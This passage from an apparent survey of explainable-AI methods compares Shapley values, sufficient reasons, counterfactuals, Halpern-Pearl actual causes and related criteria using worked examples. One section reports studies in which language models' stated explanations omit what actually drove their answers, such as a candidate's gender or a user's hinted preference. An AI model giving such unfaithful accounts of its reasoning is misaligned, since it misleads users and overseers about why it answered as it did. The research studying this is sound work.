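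The irrelevant feature's score can be any nonzero number α. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a version in which the outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. The relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores α (the tree above has α = 1/4). Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous function of two real-valued features with the same problem, so the jumps in a tree's output are not the cause.

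A fixed baseline doesn't correct the scores in this example. With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 1. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* reports that, in early experiments, such problems occurred even more often with baselines than with expected outputs.

These examples are contrived, so the same paper also examines two published decision trees. One diagnoses a disease from signs such as vomiting and a stiff neck, and the other judges whether a fruit is ripe. For 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first and 82 of the 486 to the second, some formally irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share of tested inputs with this problem ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent.

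For one patient, the sufficient reasons were {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where zone records whether the patient lives in a rural or urban area. Zone and vomiting scored 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae, which are small spots on the skin, scored −0.143 although it was irrelevant. In other patients, the presence of petechiae can guarantee the same diagnosis by itself, so knowing that they are absent lowers the expected output. For this patient, the other features determined the output whether or not petechiae were present. The score measures how much a fact changes the expected output, so a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis was based on could easily misread it.

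The critics anticipate the reply that scores and sufficient reasons measure different things. They answer that early advocates of Shapley values promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero and that any effect would show up in the scores. The tree is a counterexample to both promises if "influence" means influence on this output. It doesn't contradict the axiom about features that never change v, because x2 changes the expected output when x1 is unknown. So the mathematics is sound, but it is a mistake to assume that a feature's share of the output's distance from the average shows whether that feature fixed the output.

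### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace v. Their version is

v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

In the tree at (1, 1), x1 guarantees the output and x2 doesn't, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. A feature scores zero under this definition exactly when it is formally irrelevant. Because guarantees are monotonic, adding a feature changes v by 0 or 1, so no negative change can cancel a positive one. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that measures of voting power have used a function of this kind since 1954, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient sets.

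For the five-feature classifier, the sufficient reasons at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) were {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}, so the scores depend only on the order in which x2, x3 and x4 are added. x2 completes the guarantee unless it comes before both x3 and x4, so it scores 2/3. x3 completes it only in the order x2, x3, x4, so it scores 1/6, as does x4. The other two features score 0.

These corrected scores always sum to 1, so they don't show how much the output differs from a baseline or whether a feature raised or lowered it. They also don't distinguish the OR network from the AND network, because x1 and x2 score 1/2 each in both. Formal feature attribution, the share of sufficient reasons that contain a feature, gives different scores for the two networks.

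Computing the scores requires deciding whether many sets of features guarantee the output, which is hard for neural networks. The tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores from random orders of the features and, for complex models, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset, about 0.2 or less for several others, and 0.0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong given the iris result.

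Low overlap also doesn't tell us which ranking is better, since a sample can make sets of pixels look sufficient by accident.

### Zero at one input and zero everywhere

Enouen and Liu defend the original scores by treating each one as a function of the input. Their example is

f(x1, x2) = cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2),

with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The Shapley value of x1 is cos(2πx1), which is 0 at x1 = 1/4. Nobody would conclude from this that f doesn't depend on x1, since the cosine is zero at that point and not at others. To find out whether a feature matters globally, they recommend checking whether its score varies over the inputs.

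The regression tree passes this check:

| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/4 |

The score of x1 varies, so x1 matters to the tree. This is a good reason not to drop a feature just because it scored zero once. But the criticism is about what determined the result for a particular person with the input (1, 1), and the variation doesn't explain that.

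Enouen and Liu think the real weakness of Shapley values is how they handle interactions between features. They prove that Shapley values can be used to answer every question about a model only if it has no such interactions. They therefore suggest training an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy. If it is less accurate, the Shapley values leave something out. On a bike-rental dataset, the additive model left 17.4 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.6 percent for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the additive model was right 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for the original network.

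Failing the check is more informative than passing it. The model f = x1 is additive, yet conditional replacement gives half the credit to a copy of x1 that the model ignores. Enouen and Liu's theorem is consistent with this, because when features are correlated, some additive models have interactions in the sense that matters for the scores.

### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, one cannot safely infer from a feature's score how changing the feature would change the output. For example, a positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the output. The methods in this class are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output for the baseline. They are also linear, which here means that if a model is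 a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

The idea already works with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to be f(x) − f(x'), which depends on the output at two points and on nothing else. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Network | Score at x = 2 | Slope near x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
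| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| x − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 1 | −1 |

All three get the same score, but raising x slightly would increase the output of one, leave another unchanged and decrease the third. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature case.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the baseline puts some weight on those values. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it, which is easy for ReLU networks. Under these assumptions, for every local behaviour and every number, the class contains a model that has that behaviour and for which the feature's score is that number.

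Suppose that a user looks at the score and guesses whether the output is flat or changing near x. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct guess when it is flat, and the sensitivity the chance when it is changing, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a coin flip also achieves. The plain gradient, by contrast, can separate nearly flat from clearly changing models perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough.

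A worst-case result over all possible networks might not apply to the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the change in output. They then tested whether the scores could predict which direction to move a feature and identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

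Enouen and Liu object that these tests treat a height as if it were a slope. A Shapley value describes how far the output at x lies above or below the average, so a single value shouldn't be expected to reveal the slope. They add that a user who has the scores for a range of inputs can answer all the questions in the tests. In the table above, the scores at x = 2.1 would be 1.05, 1 and 0.9, from which the user could work out all three slopes.

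The objection is correct about what the score means, but it leaves the practical criticism standing, since people do use single scores to decide which features to change. Computing scores at many inputs also adds little as a remedy. By completeness, the total of the scores always changes by exactly as much as the output does, so one could just look at the outputs.

That is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues advise, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model on the inputs that would answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near x, one can try random nearby values and see whether the output ever changes. If the model's steepness has a known limit, any sizeable change in the output must extend over a range of values, so enough random tries will find it.

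The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one calculation for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, at least 90 percent of the models whose output moves by more than 1 percent when the pixels change by 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the output never changes faster than the input.

### Dropping features with small average scores

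Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. This avoids relying on a zero score at a single point, but Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that it can still discard a feature the function depends on. They construct data that lie on a ring and a function that clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring.

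A smaller example works the same way. Suppose that x1 can be 0, 1 or 2, x2 can be 0 or 1, and only the three combinations in bold ever occur, equally often:

| Output | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | **1** | −5 |
| x1 = 1 | **−1** | 5 |
| x1 = 2 | 0 | **0** |

The real inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) have the same x2 and opposite outputs, so x1 is needed to determine the output. Marginal replacement makes x2 = 0 twice as likely as x2 = 1. At (0, 0), the expected output with neither feature present is 0. Adding x1 first changes it to (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−5) = −1. Adding x2 first leaves it at 0, and adding x1 then raises it to 1. The changes from adding x1 are therefore −1 and 1, which average to a score of 0. x1 also scores 0 at the other two real inputs, so x2 gets all of the credit, scoring 1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (1, 0).

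The cancellation depends on the outputs −5 and 5, which belong to combinations that never occur. Marginal replacement uses those combinations to compute the scores, but the average covers only inputs that do occur. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) never occur, but x1's scores there are −3 and 3, which clearly show its influence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the inference can fail only in this way when the scores are exactly zero. A feature scores zero at every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not the combination occurs, if and only if the model's output never depends on that feature at any of these combinations.

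When a feature's average score is small, there is a bound on the error from leaving the feature out. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we both compute and average the scores over inputs whose features vary independently, each with its original distribution. If the average absolute score of feature i is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use feature i matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. To apply this bound, one shuffles every column of the data independently before running SHAP. A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

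The bound is too loose to justify many decisions. With 20 features, an average score of 0.001 limits the mean squared error to 0.4, but predicting 1/2 for every input would already limit it to 0.25. The bound also applies only to the average error over shuffled rows. If realistic rows are a small fraction of those, the error on them could be larger, and a rare but decisive feature could still have a small average score.

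The test can also keep features that a new model wouldn't need. If the model uses x1 and the data contain an exact copy of it, x1 keeps a high score after shuffling even though the copy could replace it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for discarding features, and they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice but offer advice for people who use it anyway.

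## Counterfactuals and actual causes

A contrastive explanation lists features that could flip the output, but not the values they would need. Someone denied a loan may find a specific case more useful, such as a similar applicant who would have got it. The usual way to find such a case is to search for the closest input with a different output. The features that differ between the two inputs count as relevant.

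### The nearest input with a different output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats this as an optimization problem. Given an input x and a desired output y', find the x' that minimizes

d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y',

where d is a measure of distance. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) describes x' in Lewis's terms, as a close possible world with a different outcome. For a neural network, the search starts from several random inputs and improves each one step by step. It then keeps the best result, because any single run can get stuck.

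Which change is smallest depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a declined applicant would have got the loan with either €6,000 more income or two fewer late payments. If we compare the raw numbers, 2 is less than 6,000, so the change in late payments is smaller. But if the table records income in units of €10,000, the income change is 0.6, which is less than 2.

To avoid this dependence on units, the 2017 paper divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median. If this is €10,000 for income and 1 for late payments, the two changes become 0.6 and 2, so income is the answer. Among applicants with more similar incomes, the deviation for income might be only €2,000. The changes are then 3 and 2, and the answer is late payments. The measure also can't be used for rare features. If most applicants have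 never been bankrupt, the deviation for bankruptcies is zero, and we can't divide by it.

The paper recommends this measure only as a sensible first choice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several other measures in use and reports that the choice of measure significantly affects the results. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some methods change as few features as possible, while others allow more features to change as long as the total shift is small.

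The AND network shows how these can differ. If its inputs can take any value, lowering its output at (1, 1, 1) from 1 to 1/2 requires x1 + x2 to fall from 2 to 1.5.

| Distance to minimize | Nearest inputs | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| number of features changed | x1 or x2 falls by 0.5 | x1 or x2 |
| sum of the changes | x1 and x2 fall by 0.5 in total, split in any way | x1, x2 or both |
| straight-line distance | x1 and x2 fall by 0.25 each | both |

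Only the straight-line distance has a unique answer here, and that answer changes two features when one would do.

When several inputs tie for closest, we can report them all. Ignatiev and colleagues define a closest-world counterfactual that covers every input at the minimum distance, which they measure by the number of features changed. For the AND network with features that are each 0 or 1, this counterfactual is "if x1 or x2 had been 0, the output would have been 0". Computing it requires finding all the contrastive explanations of the smallest size and all the new values that flip the output.

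Even a complete list of the nearest inputs with a different output can leave out relevant features. The five-feature classifier accepts (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and the nearest input it rejects differs only in x2. The features x3 and x4 are also formally relevant, but flipping the output through them takes two changes, so they aren't on the list.

Users may also want the suggested changes to be realistic and within the applicant's power, and methods differ in how much weight they give these aims. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals with significantly different feature values. One method may therefore change a feature that another leaves unchanged.

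### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause requires a causal model but no measure of distance. The model consists of variables and structural equations, which determine each variable's value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value.

The current version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of variables X, with their actual values, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

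1. The variables in X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There are other values for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not occur if we gave X the other values while holding W at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

Holding a variable at its actual value means that it keeps that value even if its equation would now give a different one. Variables outside X and W follow their equations. In the preempted rock-throwing case, the equations are:

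- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The window breaks if either rock hits.

With these equations, Suzy's throw is a cause under the definition and Billy's is not, as in Woodward's procedure. Suzy's throw qualifies because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

### When features do not influence one another

Suppose the model contains only the input features and the output, and no feature influences another. Holding other features at their actual values then makes no difference, because they would keep those values anyway. Condition 2 now requires only that some change to X changes the output, and condition 3 requires X to be minimal. The actual causes are therefore exactly the contrastive explanations, as *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025)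 proves. So a feature belongs to some actual cause exactly when it is formally relevant.

In the OR network at (1, 1, 1), the cause of the output is the pair {x1, x2}, and each feature is only part of a cause. In the AND network, {x1} and {x2} are separate causes. Halpern illustrates the same two cases with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could start alone, or that needs both. Halpern considers this distinction arguably an advantage of the definition. In the loan example with a short contract and a biased system, the cause of the rejection is also a pair, contract length and ethnicity. McDonnell reaches a similar conclusion by asking which interventions would get the applicant the loan, since both features would have to change.

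Under the earlier versions of the definition (2001 and 2005), x1 and x2 are each a cause of the OR network's output. Like Woodward's treatment of rocks that strike together, these versions let us give W values it did not actually have, provided the outcome still occurs while X keeps its actual value. If we set either input to 0, the output depends on the other.

This extra freedom can also lead the definition to count features as causes when they had no influence on the result. In an example Halpern takes from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, so A's position is irrelevant. But if we move B to 1, the lamp stays on only because A matches B, so the earlier versions count A as a cause. The 2015 version doesn't, because B was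 not actually at 1.

The choice of variables matters here too. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, for whether there was only lightning, only a match, or both. We can do the same for the OR network, with variables for whether only x1 is 1, only x2 is 1, or both are. If we then set x1 to 0 and hold "only x2 is 1" at its actual value, false, none of the three is true and the output falls to 0. Then x1 is a cause by itself, and so is x2. Halpern defends this by arguing that anyone who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about, as well as whether it did.

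Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original version into a score. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to change before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, it is 1.

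In the OR network, one other feature has to change before x1 or x2 is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the AND network, x1 and x2 each have a responsibility of 1. x3 scores 0 in both networks. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two networks, which Shapley values with a baseline of 0 do not. However, the scores don't necessarily add up to the output. In the 11–0 election, the supporters' scores add up to 11/6.

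### When one feature influences another

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply the 2015 definition to networks whose input features influence one another. In their main example, a bank's network predicts the risk of default from five yes-or-no features: high income (X1), negative cashflow (X2), high expenses (X3), unsecured exposure (X4) and having a guarantor (X5). A score of 0.5 or more means high risk. The structural equations are

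X3 = X1 XOR U3,

X2 = (X3 and not X1) XOR U2,

X4 = (X2 and not X5) XOR U4.

X1 and X5 depend only on background factors. Each U is also a background factor and reverses the usual result when it equals 1. For example, people with high incomes usually have high expenses in this model, but someone with U3 = 1 is an exception.

One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The applicant's score is 0.66, which means high risk. If the expenses were not high, the other features would stay the same and the score would be 0.41, so the high expenses, {X3}, are a cause.

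If we remove the negative cashflow instead, the last equation makes X4 equal to 1, and the applicant is still high-risk. But if we also hold X4 at its actual value of 0, the applicant becomes low-risk, so {X2} is a cause too. It seems odd that removing the negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, but U4 = 1 makes the applicant an exception to the usual rule, and the XOR preserves that exception after the cashflow changes.

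The equations change the causes for another applicant, who has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. If we treat the features as independent, the causes of the high-risk result are {X1, X3}, {X1, X4} and {X3, X4}. With the equations, {X1} is a cause by itself, because changing this applicant's income also changes the expenses and cashflow. {X3, X4} is still a cause, but the other two pairs are no longer minimal.

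To find all the causes by brute force, we would have to consider three roles for every variable: part of the cause, held at its actual value, or free to follow its equation. With n variables, that is up to 3^n combinations. Strobel and colleagues test many of them at once. For each candidate cause, they leave the roles of the other variables undecided and calculate lower and upper bounds on the network's score:

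- If the lower bound is at least 0.5, no combination in the group changes the result, so they discard the whole group.
- If the upper bound is below 0.5, every combination changes the result, so the candidate meets condition 2.
- Otherwise, they split the group by choosing one undecided variable, which is held fixed in one half and follows its equation in the other.

For the applicant with the score of 0.66, the bounds for {X1} start at 0.08 and 1.00. After the algorithm assigns roles to X2 and X3, all four remaining groups have lower bounds of at least 0.5, so {X1} is not a cause. The algorithm tries smaller candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, so every cause it finds is minimal.

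They tested the method on randomly generated causal models with a limit of 180 seconds per instance. It found every minimal cause in all instances with up to 28 variables, which allow about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations. The median time with 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. Exhaustive search reached only 20 variables. When they looked only for causes with at most eight variables, the method solved some instances with 56 variables. The size of the neural network made little difference.

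Of the 115 instances that the method completed, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 percent had exactly one, and 18.3 percent had none because no change to the inputs moved the output far enough. An explanation that gives only one cause would therefore usually be incomplete, at least for random models like these.

For their case study, they trained a network to flag US households whose food assistance benefits may have been decided wrongly. It has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and the programme's regulations determine ten from the other ten. For instance, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two other inputs. If we treat the inputs as independent, we can change that entry without changing either of the two that determine it, which makes no sense.

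The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. With the regulations in the model, the median number of causes per profile was 23. When the researchers treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They classed 14.9 percent of the 1,118 causes found this way as spurious.

"Spurious" here means that changing the features no longer removes the flag once the derived inputs are recomputed from the others. This is stricter than the definition of a cause, which lets us hold derived inputs at their actual values. Negative cashflow in the loan example would fail the same check, although Strobel and colleagues count it as a cause. The 14.9 percent is therefore better read as the share of listed causes that would not remove the flag if someone changed them in practice.

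The network was also a weak predictor, right 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two ways of finding causes, but Strobel and colleagues warn against treating the percentage as a general estimate.

### The need for a causal model

Someone has to supply the equations, and Strobel and colleagues assume that they are given and correct. This is more plausible for the food-assistance inputs than for most data, because regulations define how those inputs are related, but the researchers still left out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household. No regulations define how income affects spending, and methods that learn causal relationships from data make their own assumptions. If the equations are wrong, the algorithm's answers are still provably minimal causes, but only within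 the wrong model.

One response is to do without a model of the inputs. The argument for marginal replacement implies that someone who only wants to know how the network responds to its inputs can treat the features as independent, in which case contrastive explanations are enough. The equations matter to someone who plans to change a feature in the world, because changing income, for example, may also affect expenses and cashflow.

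The algorithm also requires yes-or-no variables, so an analyst first has to convert income into a variable such as "high income", and the choice of threshold may affect which causes the algorithm identifies.

### Image classifiers

Researchers who apply these definitions to images usually treat the pixels as independent. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) count a minimal set of pixel values as an explanation of a label if it guarantees the label for a chosen range of images and at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause. They prove that the second condition follows from the first if the pixels are independent and the label isn't the same for every image. An image can have several such explanations. For example, a classifier might recognize a cat either from its ears and nose or from its tail and hind paws. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for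 Image Classifiers* (2023) looks for more than one explanation per image.

Explaining why something is absent is harder than explaining why it is present. Brain tumours are so rare that almost any healthy-looking pixel makes "no tumour" very probable, but nobody would accept one pixel as the explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring an explanation to make "no tumour" nearly certain. The explanation would then have to cover all the most likely tumour sites.

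Kelly and Chockler look for a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for a network's label. They rank the pixels by estimated responsibility, then copy them in that order from the photograph onto a blank image while blanking them out in the original. They stop when the copied pixels alone produce the original label and the remaining pixels no longer do. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for a network to recognize a washbasin, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary, and gave a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. With those pixels blanked out, the network classified the rest as a toilet seat.

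The sufficient sets covered about 4 percent of the image on average across three networks and three datasets. They covered about 14 percent with a ranking from the attribution method LIME. Reproducing the original confidence as well as the label required about half of the image under either ranking.

These sufficient sets offer a much weaker guarantee than sufficient reasons. They produce the right label when every other pixel is blank, but not necessarily when more of the photograph is visible. One set was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt". The results also depend on using zero as the blank value. The method tests only sets that follow the ranking, so smaller sufficient sets may exist.

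### The probability of being necessary and sufficient

Another approach is to ask how often a feature would be a cause across many inputs. Pearl defined two probabilities for this. For a feature that is 0 or 1, they are:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among inputs where the feature and the output are both 1, the share for which the output would be 0 if the feature were 0.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among inputs where both are 0, the share for which the output would be 1 if the feature were 1.

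The probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient (PNS) weights PN by the share of inputs where both are 1, and PS by the share where both are 0, and adds the results. If all eight inputs to the small networks are equally likely, we get:

| Feature | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 in the OR network | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 or x2 in the AND network | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 in either network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

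For the OR network, PNS is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 1/2. PNS is therefore the same for both networks, even though their PN and PS values differ.

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai et al., 2024) uses a version of PNS as an attribution score in a method called FANS. Here the possible cause is altering a group of features, and the effect is a change in the output above some threshold. To estimate PN, the method selects inputs for which altering the group changed the output, then alters all the other features and counts how often the output stays the same. To estimate PS, it selects inputs for which altering the other features left the output unchanged, then alters the group and counts how often the output changes.

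The FANS paper illustrates the method's advantage with a model that outputs 1 if x1 − x2 > 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0, removing any combination of features leaves the output at 0. Ordinary attribution methods may therefore give both x1 and x3 a score of zero, even though the model uses x1 and never uses x3. FANS also looks at inputs that are similar to the original only in the feature it is scoring. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5, for example, the output is 1, and setting x1 to 0 changes it to 0. FANS can therefore give a positive score to x1 but not to x3.

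Chen and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing attribution methods on six image and graph benchmarks. In this example, however, x1 gets its score from inputs with a different x2. Like the global tests, the score shows that the model can depend on x1, but it doesn't explain why the output is 0 at (1, 1, 1).

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Language models can explain their answers, and we can test those explanations by changing the input. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work. Asked which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 chose candidate B, a woman, in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose candidate A, now the woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age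 and skills but never gender.

The test measures two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that credit the concept. In the nursing example, changing gender raised the probability of choosing candidate A from 26 to 70 percent, a causal effect of 0.44. No explanation credited gender, so its explanation-implied effect was 0. The correlation between the two quantities across concepts measures how faithful the explanations are. An unfaithful explanation can be incomplete, omitting a concept that influenced the answer, or unsound, crediting one that didn't.

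In one experiment, Luo and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user likes a certain answer. On questions where the hint changed the answer, it appeared as a reason in about 22 percent of explanations from Qwen3.5-9B and 12 percent from Gemma-4-12B. The correlations on those questions were only 0.27 and 0.34.

They then tried to make the answers match the explanations. Their method removes every concept the explanation didn't identify as an influence and asks the model again in a new conversation. This raised the correlations to 0.87 and 0.92, while telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised them only to 0.48 and 0.57. The method changes what the model can respond to, so it doesn't make the original explanation any more accurate.

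The results were less clear on questions designed to reveal social bias. These describe two people who differ in an attribute such as age or disability, then ask something that the description doesn't settle. The correlations for three models were already between 0.62 and 0.78. The method raised them to between 0.79 and 0.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, it cut the number of influential concepts missing from the explanations from 12 to 6. For Qwen3.5-9B, that number didn't fall, because the model's explanations cited different concepts each time it answered the same question.

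The test relies on another language model to identify the concepts and edit the question, and mistakes at either step affect the results. Luo and colleagues also treat the concepts as independent, although removing one can change the meaning of the remaining text. Like other tests that change one thing at a time, this one misses redundant concepts. If either of a candidate's two qualifications would be enough for the model to choose them, an accurate explanation that cites both would look unsound.

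## Redundant features and how each criterion treats them

At the test input (1, 1, 1), either x1 or x2 alone is enough to determine the OR network's output, so each makes the other redundant. The table shows each criterion's result for this case, with the AND network for comparison.

| Criterion | x1 and x2 in the OR network | x1 and x2 in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Strong relevance (global) | yes | yes |
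| Gradient | 0 each | 1 each |
| Leave-one-out effect, baseline 0 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Permutation importance (global) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Formal relevance | both | both |
| Formal necessity | neither | both |
| Share of sufficient reasons | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value, absent features equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 1/8 each | 3/8 each |
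| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Actual causes (2015 definition) | the pair {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Probability of being necessary and sufficient (global) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The feature x3 scores 0 or counts as irrelevant in every row. The gradient, the leave-one-out effect and formal necessity therefore treat x1 and x2 in the OR network like a feature that the network ignores. Six other criteria count x1 and x2 as relevant but give the same result for both networks, so they don't show whether one feature can replace the other. Only the share of sufficient reasons, Shapley values with random replacement, actual causes and responsibility count x1 and x2 as relevant and also show whether one can replace the other.

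### Three kinds of redundancy

People call a feature redundant when other features are also enough to determine the output, when another feature duplicates it in the data, or when the network's weights already contain the information it supplies.

Whether several features are each enough to determine the output depends on the input as well as the network. In the AND network at (0, 0), either zero is enough to make the output 0. Similarly, suppose a lender requires both a high income and a clean payment record, and an applicant has neither. Correcting one problem won't change the refusal, so neither problem is formally necessary, but each is a sufficient reason. The usual baseline of 0 is useless here because it is the same as the input. With a baseline of 1, each feature has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of −1/2. Refusals like this are probably common, since they occur whenever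 a model requires applicants to meet every condition and someone fails two or more.

When two features are always equal in the data, each is only weakly relevant, but the network's output may still depend on both. Suppose the output is their average, (x1 + x2) / 2. Setting x1 to 0 at (1, 1) lowers the output to 1/2, so neither feature is enough by itself to keep the output at 1. Conversely, in McDonnell's loan example, the short contract and the applicant's ethnicity each guarantee a refusal, although neither copies the other.

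An input can also repeat what the weights already hold. A language model that has learned the capital of France will name it with or without a passage that says so. We can imitate this in the OR network by replacing x2 with a constant 1, which gives

f = 1 − ReLU(−x1).

The output is now 1 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so x1 is irrelevant under every criterion in the table, including Shapley values. Averaging over contexts reveals a redundant feature only if its substitute is missing from some of them. Here the substitute is the constant, which is present whichever input features are chosen.

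### How copies share the credit

Suppose any one of k features is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1. If we add the features in random order, the output rises when we add the first of the k. Each is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

This can rank important features below minor ones. Consider the network

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) + 0.4 x4

at (1, 1, 1, 1). The first three features are copies of a signal worth 1, and x4 is a separate signal worth 0.4. With a baseline of 0, we get:

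| | x1, x2 or x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output with only this feature present | 1 | 0.4 |

Both scores rank x4 first, even though any one copy produces more of the output by itself than x4 does. With only two copies, each would score 1/2 and rank above x4, so adding the third changes the ranking without changing the output. The Shapley values are still correct as shares, since the three copies' scores add up to 1, but one copy's share doesn't measure the importance of the information it carries.

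For each copy of the signal, the integrated gradients score and the degree of responsibility are also 1/k. Regression on random deletions, as in ContextCite, gives scores that shrink faster as k grows. A copy affects the output only when the deletions remove all the others, so without the penalty its weight is 1/2^(k−1). With five copies, each has a weight of 1/16 but a Shapley value of 1/5.

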